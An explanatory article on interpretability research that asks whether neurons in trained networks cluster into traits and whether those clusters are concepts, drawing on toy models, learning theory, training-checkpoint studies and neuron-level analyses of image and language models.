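# Do neurons in large neural networks cluster into traits, and are those clusters concepts?

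## What does it mean to say that neurons cluster into traits?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small calculating units, called neurons, arranged in layers so that each layer's outputs feed the next. The largest networks run chatbots and recognise images. Programmers choose the layout, but an automatic training procedure sets the numbers inside, so nobody knows in advance what a given neuron will respond to. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of these networks and try to find out by measurement and experiment.

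A popular summary of the findings is roughly that training makes neurons take on related high-level traits, that these traits cluster, and that the clusters are the network's concepts. These claims need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false. "Trait" can mean either a property of things in the world, such as being an animal, or a property of how a chatbot behaves, such as flattering its users.

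### From neurons to directions

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function called a nonlinearity:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice for f turns every negative total into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. Without a function like this, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

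Chatbots run on transformers, a network design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then the feed-forward part, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. In research on language models, "neuron" normally means a unit of the feed-forward part. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines it this way and notes that a layer typically has four times as many neurons as a token's list has numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers.

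A neuron's input weights determine when it is active. Each neuron also has output weights, a second list of numbers that the layer multiplies by the activation to get the neuron's contribution to the output. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes the output of the whole feed-forward part as a sum of these contributions, H₁V₁ + H₂V₂ + …, where H is a neuron's activation and V its output weights.

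The layer then adds its output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Every later layer takes its input from this total. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also noticed neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights. Such a neuron may erase from the stream the information that activates it, so knowing what activates a neuron isn't enough to know what it does.

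Many current models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two quantities, each computed from its own weighted sum of the input. This activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show that a gated neuron responds to one input pattern when its activation is strongly positive and to a different, nearly unrelated pattern when it is strongly negative. The neuron's contribution to the stream also changes sign. They therefore count every neuron twice, once for each sign, and the two sides are known as the neuron's poles. Feldhus and Kopf follow the older convention that a neuron "fires" when its activation is positive, which ignores the negative pole.

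All the weights come from training by gradient descent, and no one assigns a neuron a topic at any step. During training, a language model receives a piece of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. For each weight, gradient descent calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This is repeated over a very large amount of text.

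A feature is a property of the input that the trained network encodes. A single neuron may encode it, or a direction may, meaning a weighted combination of activations. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of one on that neuron and zero on the rest. There is some reason to treat these single-neuron directions as special, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream, by contrast, has no natural axes: Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, along with the weights attached to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on a test of subject–verb agreement. They looked for the smallest set of units that could account for Llama-3.1-8B's choice of verb form. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron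 activations than when they were the coordinates of the MLP's output.

A small invented example shows why directions matter all the same. Two neurons, B and C, have these activations on four words:

| | dog | wolf | sedan | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron B | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron C | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| B + C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B − C | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

No cut-off on B puts the animals on one side and the vehicles on the other, because B gives wolf and sedan the same value. C fails too, since it gives dog and lorry the same value. The sum B + C separates animals from vehicles perfectly. The difference B − C sorts the four words another way, putting dog and sedan, which a family might keep at home, against wolf and lorry. So two neurons carry two features here, and neither feature is legible in B or C alone. (According to the hypothesis of superposition, networks go further and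 store more features than they have neurons, by letting directions overlap.)

### Clusters of inputs, of neurons and of patterns

The claim that neurons cluster into traits can mean three different things, depending on whether "cluster" applies to the inputs that excite a neuron, the neurons themselves, or the patterns of activation that different inputs produce.

Applied to inputs, the claim means that everything that excites a given neuron shares a trait. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular 2023 essay, describes the ideal case, a neuron that fires every time the input involves a dog and never otherwise. The claim doesn't require the neuron to fire for every dog. If it responds to a few breeds and nothing else, its inputs still share a trait. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire defends a looser version, quoted in the newsletter post *I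 Can See Everything*. He reports that in preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had "one main job", often with small related offshoots. This estimate is about individual poles, so it doesn't show whether neurons act in groups.

In the second sense, neurons cluster when the network repeatedly uses the same ones together for one job. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for such groups. One group it found has six neurons, each in a different layer, that together raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after "an". This job is well defined, but it is a point of grammar, and few people would call it a high-level trait. Evidence that neurons form groups is therefore not necessarily evidence that the groups correspond to traits.

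Finally, saying that traits cluster can mean that related inputs are close together in a space with one dimension per neuron. An input's activations are its coordinates in this space, so with two neurons, dog might be at (3, 1) and wolf at (1, 3).

Each of these can hold without the others. Suppose a later layer uses the sum of B and C to detect animals. B and C then do a job together, though B responds to a mixture of animals and vehicles. Related words also lie no closer together than unrelated ones. The four words sit at the corners of a square, with dog 2.83 units from both wolf and sedan.

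Suppose B and C are replaced with four neurons, one for each word, and each neuron is active only on its own word. Every neuron then has a clear meaning, but no two are ever active together, and dog is equally far from lorry and wolf.

A group of neurons can respond more similarly to things of the same kind even when no single neuron separates the kinds. Suppose four neurons have the values (1, 1, 2, 2) for dog, (2, 2, 1, 1) for wolf, (1, 0, 1, 0) for sedan and (0, 1, 0, 1) for lorry. Each neuron gives some animal and some vehicle the same value, so none of them separates animals from vehicles. Yet the two animals are 2 units apart, as are the two vehicles, while each animal is about 2.45 units from each vehicle. This doesn't imply that the rest of the network uses the arrangement. Even an untrained network with random weights tends to produce similar activations for similar inputs.

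Whether any such cluster counts as a concept depends on how strictly the word is defined. Feldhus and Kopf use it for any human-understandable description of a pattern or property that a model has learned to represent, which is less strict than the definitions in philosophical and psychological theories of concepts.

### Traits of things and traits of character

A trait can describe what a text is about, such as animals, or how a model answers, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them. The two are easy to confuse because the same words name both. A model may process a novel about a flatterer, with many neurons active that respond to flattery, and then answer the reader's next question bluntly. Finding neurons that are active on flattering text would therefore be weak evidence that the model itself flatters.

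Work on distress shows what connecting the two requires. Shabalin and Piotrowski started with a procedure that gives a model impossible arithmetic puzzles and firmly rejects its answers. They condensed it into one short prompt for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and added to the model's activations a direction that pushes it towards distressed replies. They then traced the direction's effect through the neurons in later layers and used a second model, Claude Haiku, to pick out those plausibly related to apology and distress. The trace links these neurons to what Gemma was about to write, which examples of distressed text could not have done. But because the researchers selected neurons for this theme, the result cannot show how much of the distressed behaviour such neurons account for.

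### Observing and intervening

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large body of text through the model and list the passages on which the neuron is most active. A person or another language model then looks for what these passages have in common and writes a label such as "legal clauses". But the list covers only the top of the neuron's activation range. B has its highest value on dog, so someone reading only the top passages would call it a dog neuron and never see that it responds equally to wolf and sedan. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this problem in practice when they tested how distinctive the passages that activate a neuron are. With passages from the top of the range, neurons did about as well as the units of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. With passages from the whole range, the neurons scored noticeably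 lower than the transcoder units.

A linear probe tests whether a feature is present in many activations taken together. The researcher collects labeled inputs (animal, not animal) and fits one weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum predicts the label. In the example above, "B + C is greater than 2" is a probe for animals. A successful probe shows that a simple weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the units are about that information. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected neurons in this way as detectors for 1,500 two-word phrases, and the neurons' average score was 0.988, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then looked up the passage that activated each selected unit most strongly. The phrase was what activated the unit in 75.6% of cases for transcoder units, but in almost none for neurons.

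Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. It is the cosine of the angle between them, calculated by adding up the products of their matching entries and dividing by the lengths of both vectors. The value is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Researchers use it to compare the patterns for two inputs, or two directions. The score depends heavily on where one puts zero. In the example, dog and wolf score 0.6, but sedan and lorry score −1, although B + C does not distinguish them. Subtracting the average of the four patterns first, a common step, lowers the score for dog and wolf to 0.

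Top examples, probes and cosine similarity all measure correlations. Suppose the later layers use B but not C. The probe on B + C would still separate animals from vehicles without error, and the animal direction would look just as convincing, but changing C would have no effect on the output. Correlations therefore can't show whether the network uses a feature or whether the feature is only readable from the activations. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output.

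Ablation removes a neuron's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero so that its output weights add nothing to the stream, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes. But the neuron's activation may seldom be zero, and the model may then go wrong merely because its state is unusual. Arora and colleagues therefore mainly use mean ablation, which substitutes the neuron's average activation over a set of texts. If the output changes, the neuron mattered on that input, but it may also have mattered without any change if other neurons made up for its loss. Shilov and colleagues found this in their six-neuron group, where removing any one neuron did almost no damage but removing several began to disrupt the prediction badly, so testing the neurons one at a time would have missed all six. The reverse test keeps the group and ablates the other neurons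 in the same layers, to check whether the group is enough by itself.

In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the model's activations, or sets chosen neurons to a fixed value, and observes how the output changes. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama that link a city to its state, as a step toward naming the state's capital, and could change the model's answer by steering them. A clean change like this is good evidence that the neurons influence the answer. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model can encode something without encoding it along a single direction. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a model of a car on a hill whose internal patterns for the car's position do not lie along a straight line. Moving the activations straight from one position to another garbled the output partway, and on some paths the car jumped to a different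 place.

Probes and steering both require a guess about which feature to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces candidates without one. It is a second, smaller program that researchers train on the activations of the first, and it has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of values f, by weighted sums and a nonlinearity. The decoder tries to rebuild x from f, as a sum of learned directions, one for each entry in f. Training minimises

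‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The squared term is the reconstruction loss, which penalises mistakes in the copy. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active entry costly, so that the autoencoder describes each input with only a few directions from its large dictionary. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Given enough animals and vehicles, an autoencoder might devote one entry to the direction B + C, and a researcher could discover the animal feature by reading that entry's top examples.

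The directions this training produces are hypotheses. Shilov and colleagues object that the training rewards an accurate copy of the activations and ignores what the model computes from them. Arora and colleagues add that the copy is never exact, so the dictionary misses part of the model's state. A direction can improve the copy without affecting the model's output, and testing whether it has an effect requires ablation or steering on the original model.

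## Why would training group related things together?

Gradient descent lowers the loss, but it has no rule for grouping related things. If related inputs end up with similar activation patterns, either the similarity helps with the task or it follows from how weights grow during training. Researchers worked out examples of both in very small networks before today's language models existed.

### Hinton's family trees

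Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each had twelve people, and the two family trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Given a person and one of twelve relations, such as father or niece, the network had to pick out everyone related to that person in that way. The two trees contain 104 such facts.

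The input had 24 units for the people and 12 for the relations. To ask for Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on the Colin unit and the aunt unit and left the rest at zero. This input contains no information about which people are similar, because the inputs for any two people differ in the same way. The person units fed six hidden units (neurons between input and output), and the relation units fed another six. Both groups of six fed a layer of twelve, which fed another six, and those fed 24 output units, one for each person.

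Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times. He used back-propagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how a change in each weight would alter the error. The trained network answered all 100 facts correctly. On the four facts he had held back, it got all four right in one run and three in another run that started from different random weights.

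The weights into the six hidden units for people are more informative than the four test facts, which are too few to show much about generalisation. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these traits was in the input. Most of the units did not depend on nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as their Italian counterpart, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

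According to Hinton, such traits let the network use one unit for many facts. Suppose a hidden unit is active for old people. A unit in the next layer can combine this with the relation "husband", which normally joins people of the same generation, to predict that the answer is also old. That inference works for every married person in both trees. Memorising direct links between a person and an answer would fail on the held-back facts, because in training those people had appeared only with other answers.

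None of the six person units tracked sex, although most people would name it before family branch. Hinton suggested this was probably because each relation already fixes the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is always female. The sex of the person in the question was therefore redundant, while one of the six relation units encoded only the sex of the answer. He expected that a relation such as "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to encode the person's sex. So the network's groupings depended on which traits helped to predict the answers, and a different set of questions about the same people could have produced different groupings.

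The experiment also used weight decay, which can produce groups of similar neurons. After every update, Hinton shrank each weight by 0.2%, which amounts to adding the sum of the squared weights to the error. Two units with weights of w/2 add (w/2)² + (w/2)² = w²/2 to that sum, half as much as one unit with a weight of w. Hinton noticed that pairs of units sometimes developed very similar weights for this reason. Weight decay can therefore lead several neurons to do the same job, even when one would be enough.

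### Why broad distinctions can come first

Usefulness explains why a trait might appear at some point in training, but not when. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2019, derived the timing exactly for a simplified network. They removed the nonlinearity, so that the output is just two tables of weights applied one after the other:

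ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here x identifies an item, such as a canary, and ŷ lists the properties the network predicts for it. Because it has no nonlinearity, this deep linear network can compute only what a single table of weights can, but it learns very differently.

A small data set based on theirs has four items and seven properties:

| | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
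| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition rewrites any such table as a sum of simpler patterns, called modes:

table = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v gives every item a value, u gives every property a value, and the singular value s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. The modes of this table are easy to interpret:

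| Mode | Items | Properties | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | all four alike | chiefly "grows" | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animal against plant | canary and salmon against oak and rose | chiefly "moves" against "has roots" | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | canary against salmon | "flies" against "swims" | 1 |
| Oak against rose | oak against rose | "has bark" against "has petals" | 1 |

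The singular values come from counting shared properties, so a mode is strong when many items share many properties. A canary has three properties, and it shares two of them with the salmon and one with each plant. Each singular value is the square root of a sum of these counts. For the mode in which all four items count alike, the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animal against plant, the plants count negatively, so the sum is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For canary against salmon, the salmon counts negatively and the plants count as zero, so the sum is 3 − 2 = 1.

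Saxe and colleagues showed that if the weights start small and random, and change slowly, the network learns each mode independently of the others. Let a be the strength that a mode has reached so far. It grows according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time. The factor a is there because the network's version of the mode is a product of a weight in W₁ and a weight in W₂, and gradient descent changes each of the two in proportion to the other. While both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. Growth then accelerates, and the factor s − a stops it once the mode has reached its full strength. The result is an S-shaped curve:

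a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Starting from a₀ = ε, a mode needs a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to come within ε of its full strength. The time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so stronger modes finish sooner. In a network with a single table of weights there is no product, growth follows τ da/dt = s − a, and the time is τ ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s at all. With ε = 0.001, the times in units of τ are:

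| Mode | Two tables of weights | One table of weights |
|---|---|---|
| All living things | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animal against plant | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The hidden layer also changes as the network learns each mode. An item's position along a mode's axis is √a times its value in v. While the network has learned only the living-things mode, all four items have the same hidden pattern. The animal–plant mode then separates them into two pairs 1.32 units apart, with canary and salmon still in the same position. Once the last two modes have grown, canary and salmon are 1.41 apart, and each is 1.65 from both oak and rose. This sequence, in which broad groups separate before their members do, is called progressive differentiation. Researchers had seen it earlier in simulations of nonlinear networks, and psychologists have described something similar in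 young children.

For a while in the middle of training, the network groups the items more tightly than the data justify. By the end of training, its prediction for "a salmon flies" is the sum of 0.25 from the living-things mode, 0.25 from the animal-against-plant mode and −0.5 from the canary-against-salmon mode, which is correctly zero. Before the last mode has grown, the prediction is 0.5 for both canary and salmon, because the network treats both simply as animals. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who insist that worms have bones. They also proved that a network with one table of weights never makes such errors.

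The theory gives a condition for learning a category at all. Suppose K₀ items tend to share Kf properties, in a data set of N₀ items and Nf properties that is otherwise noise. The network picks up the category only if its coherence

C = SNR × K₀Kf / √(N₀Nf)

is above 1, where SNR (the signal-to-noise ratio) measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26 and is learnable. With 30 items it would be 0.95, and the network would miss it.

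The network learns distinctions in order of how much of the data they explain. Broad distinctions often explain more and so have larger singular values, but not always. If categories at a middle level, such as birds and fish, differ very sharply from each other, the distinction between them can have a larger singular value than the broader one above it, and the network then learns the middle level first.

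### From tables of properties to text

A language model learns from which words follow which, not from a table of animals and their properties. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, showed that this information can take the table's place. They consider a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning a stretch of preceding text. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's average, which removes whatever all the words have in common. In the example above, this would delete the living-things mode and leave the animal-versus-plant mode as the strongest. Earlier work had linked this matrix to the vectors that a network learns for words and contexts if training goes on long enough.

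A two-layer transformer trained on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …" learned broad classes before finer ones, as the theory predicts. It separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data. Finer classes, such as things that live in water, emerged between passes 40 and 200.

The modes were harder to interpret in more ordinary text. In simplified versions of a collection of children's stories and of Wikipedia articles, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts, most individual modes had no meaning that a person could name. Readable groups appeared only when Zhao and Thrampoulidis combined the strongest five to seven modes and grouped words with the same pattern of plus and minus signs. They then found past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. So the modes, which the theory identifies as the units of learning, are not necessarily traits, even when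 the words fall into recognisable groups. The proof of the order of learning also relies on squared error instead of the loss that language models use, and the account of the final arrangement assumes vectors at least as long as the vocabulary, which real models don't have.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from an even simpler statistic, how often two words occur near each other. They measured relatedness with WordNet, a hand-built database that links each word to more general ones, such as owl to bird and bird to animal. They found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words. Assuming only this decline, they proved that the main axes of variation among word vectors split a symmetrical tree of words from the top down, first separating animals from plants, then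 birds from fish and trees from flowers.

The prediction held for many small trees sampled from WordNet, in two sets of vectors. One set came from word2vec, an older method that learns from co-occurrence. The other came from Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, which uses these vectors to score possible next tokens. Both sets matched the theory much better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. The vectors were measured after training, so the results describe their final arrangement but don't show when a model learns each part of it.

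The result weakens a popular argument that hierarchies appear in a model's vectors because they are useful. Park and colleagues found that the direction from "animal" to "bird" is nearly at right angles to the animal direction, and explained that this would let a model switch from bird to fish while still representing an animal. Nava and Wyart obtained the same near-right angles from co-occurrence alone, so a hierarchy in a model's vectors is weak evidence that the model has any mechanism for handling hierarchies. Their result doesn't rule one out, since their theory covers word2vec and they leave open whether it extends to the training of transformers.

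### Why single neurons might match traits

All of this concerns directions and distances. It gives no reason to expect a trait in any single neuron, because a linear network's hidden layer, like the residual stream, has no natural axes. If R is a rotation, then

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)

so rotating the hidden patterns and undoing the rotation in the next table of weights leaves every output unchanged. Suppose one hidden neuron carries animal against plant and another carries canary against salmon. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each neuron carries an equal mixture of the two, yet the network makes the same predictions, and the distances between the items are the same as before. Saxe and colleagues accordingly find that training fixes the hidden patterns only up to a rotation. Their theory explains why related inputs cluster, and it would be just as true of a network in which no neuron had a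 clear meaning.

Hinton's units did line up with traits, and weight decay cannot be the reason, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. But his network also had a nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' totals first changes its effect. This makes the neurons' own axes different from other directions. For example, a function that turns negative values into zero changes a pair of totals from (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the totals become (1.41, 0). The function leaves these unchanged because neither is negative, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

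The feed-forward layers of a transformer apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which gives them what *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with single neurons, because the nonlinearity can then keep or suppress one feature without affecting another. But the alignment isn't guaranteed, and *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that it often doesn't happen.

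Experiments confirm that the axes matter. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that randomly rotating a network's layers increased its errors about as much as leaving those layers untrained. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) traces the special axes to the form of the nonlinearity. Most nonlinearities are applied to each neuron separately, which favours the neurons' axes, and activations may gather along them.

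If features line up with neurons, separate training runs on the same data should produce matching neurons, though possibly in a different order. The evidence for this is mixed. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* paired the neurons of separately trained networks and found that they correlated less than those of two untrained networks, except when the networks were very narrow. But *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) presents evidence that individual neurons' responses are reproducible across networks, even in deeper layers. It tests this by gradually rotating one network's axes and checking whether the match with the other network declines.

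These findings are compatible, because neurons may match their counterparts better than a rotated set would and still match them poorly. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) starts from the premise that separate runs often produce essentially the same features in a layer and differ mainly in which neuron has which. That would be hard to explain if neurons acquired their features by chance, but since the premise is only that this happens often, many neurons could still lack a counterpart.

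### Following language models through training

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use these to test whether models trained on real text learn things in a particular order. Most of this work uses Pythia, a family of models released for this kind of study, or OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI.

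At first sight, features appear in the reverse of the order that Saxe and colleagues predict. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints. This let them follow the same feature through training. After one billion and four billion tokens, the features that mattered most for the grammatical tests detected things like suffixes and irregular plurals. One responded to plural nouns ending in "-ists". After 286 billion tokens, they increasingly covered more abstract classes, such as named entities and nouns from technical writing. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders, and found that most features begin to form around a particular point in training and that more complex ones form later. They link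 this to two stages described in earlier work, which they call a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes a similar sequence in a model of English and Japanese. Early in training, most sparse-autoencoder features responded to tokens with no common meaning. By the middle of training, many responded to related words within one language. Later, a growing share responded to words with the same meaning in both languages. Over the same period, features shifted from responding to particular tokens towards responding to more abstract concepts.

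*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) estimates roughly when models learn morphology (the forms that words take) and when they learn meaning. In Pythia, progress on morphology levelled off between one and ten billion training tokens, and progress on meaning only after 100 billion. In OLMo 3, the corresponding figures were 10 to 100 billion and two trillion. The figures for meaning show when a word's vector settles, because they are based on the similarity between the vector at each checkpoint and the vector at the end of training. A model might distinguish animals from plants well before then.

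These results may not conflict with the theory, which predicts that a model first learns whatever explains most of the data, even if a person wouldn't call it broad or abstract. A suffix such as "-ists" is a narrow feature, but such endings help predict the next word in many more sentences than the difference between birds and fish does. The theory also leaves out the possibility that a model must learn to recognise words before it can group them by meaning. However, none of these checkpoint studies measured how much of the training data each feature explains, so this way of reconciling the results is untested. For models trained on ordinary text, there is better evidence that simple features come before abstract ones than that broad features come before narrow ones. The clearest confirmation of the broad-to-narrow order is still Zhao and Thrampoulidis's small transformer.

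Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, examined the mechanism more directly, by asking when the loss acts on a concept. They took 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 410 million and one billion parameters, and twelve properties of words, including word frequency, part of speech, and whether a noun names a person, a place or some other kind of thing. At each checkpoint they fitted a probe for each property, which gave them the directions that encode it. Then they calculated how the loss would respond to small changes in the residual stream, and what share of this sensitivity lay along the concept's directions. They compared this share with what randomly chosen directions would receive:

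engagement = log₂(share of sensitivity ÷ share expected by chance)

An engagement of 1 means twice the chance level. Concept Energy is a probe's engagement minus that of a control probe trained on arbitrary labels.

Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. So the loss usually acts on a concept's directions before the concept becomes easy to read from the activations. But this result depends on using the first peak. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that point came before the probe's steepest improvement for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model.

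Behaviour can lag further behind, so a researcher may be able to read a concept from a model before it shows in what the model does. In the smaller model, a probe for whether the coming verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around training step 300, and Concept Energy peaked at about step 360. The model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose most steeply only around step 1,400.

In the linear theory, the pressure on a mode rises once and fades as the error disappears. In Pythia, about 45% of the Concept Energy curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some peaks came long after the probe had stopped improving. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may need to keep reinforcing a concept, or may learn it at several points. They also warn that neither Concept Energy nor a probe is evidence that the model uses the concept.

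The arrangement of concepts also settles unevenly. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compares 30 checkpoints of OLMo, half from its long general training and half from a shorter second stage. During general training, the arrangement followed an overall trend but varied from one checkpoint to the next. In the second stage, OLMo's developers gradually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, to zero. The arrangements differed while the rate was high and converged as it fell. A single checkpoint from the middle of training is therefore an unreliable guide to how the finished model will group things.

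These checkpoint studies track directions or whole patterns of activation, so they don't show how a single neuron acquires its meaning. Cammarata has suggested that a neuron may start by responding to one pattern and extend to related ones as training continues, a process he calls recursive generalization.

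## Does a single neuron respond to a single thing?

If neurons develop as Cammarata suggests, each neuron should end up responding to one pattern and others much like it. Researchers were looking for neurons with a single meaning long before today's chatbots, and they found convincing examples, first in image classifiers. They also found many neurons with no obvious single meaning, which seemed to be the majority in language models.

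### Neurons in image networks

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well single units match concepts that people have names for. They studied convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its activations form a map of the image. They compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials and other things, mostly marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, and treated everything above that level as the unit's region. They then compared this region with the region of each concept:

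score = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them

A unit that marks every lamp and nothing else scores 1 for "lamp". Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient because two regions of equal size reach 0.04 when they share only about 8% of their area.

People also judged the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image network, that was trained to recognise places. For 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, raters accepted a description that people had written earlier. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. Some of the mismatches occurred because Broden didn't contain the right label.

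Bau and colleagues then tested whether the match depends on the neurons' own axes. When they randomly rotated the layer's 256 activations, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If most directions corresponded to some concept, the rotation would have made little difference.

The task affected which concepts had detectors, as in Hinton's family trees. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs developed almost no colour detectors. Networks trained to recognise places had detectors for more concepts than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising several things in it.

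*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes more abstract neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. Some neurons in the last convolutional layer of the part of CLIP that processes images respond to a subject in any form. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". In a sample of 50 neurons from this layer, the researchers judged 76% interpretable and 6% uninterpretable. The other 18% were polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

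These judgements use a loose definition of a single thing. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to real spiders. To study a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, Goh and colleagues hand-labeled about 650 images chosen to cover different levels of activation. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responds to people who worked with him, such as Mike Pence, and pictures of Martin Luther King or rainbow flags make its activation negative. The researchers compare such a neuron to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. Someone who looks at the whole range instead of only the peak might call this a neuron for one side of American politics rather than a Trump neuron.

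Most people that CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. The model represents them with a combination of neurons, often ones that respond to related subjects. For example, the combination for Pence includes the Trump neuron. Whether someone has their own neuron seems to depend partly on how often they appear in the training data.

### Neurons in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes that use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe uses only the neuron that best predicts the feature.

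The clearest matches were neurons that respond to the overall kind of text, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron is active on French text. Another is active on the word "return" in code written in Go, but not in other programming languages. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, the loss rose by only 0.2%, which suggests that other neurons carried much of the same information.

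Gurnee and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that even these neurons have only one meaning. The French neuron is also active on French names in other languages, so "French text" isn't quite the right description. A neuron might also have a second meaning so rare that a random sample of text would never contain it.

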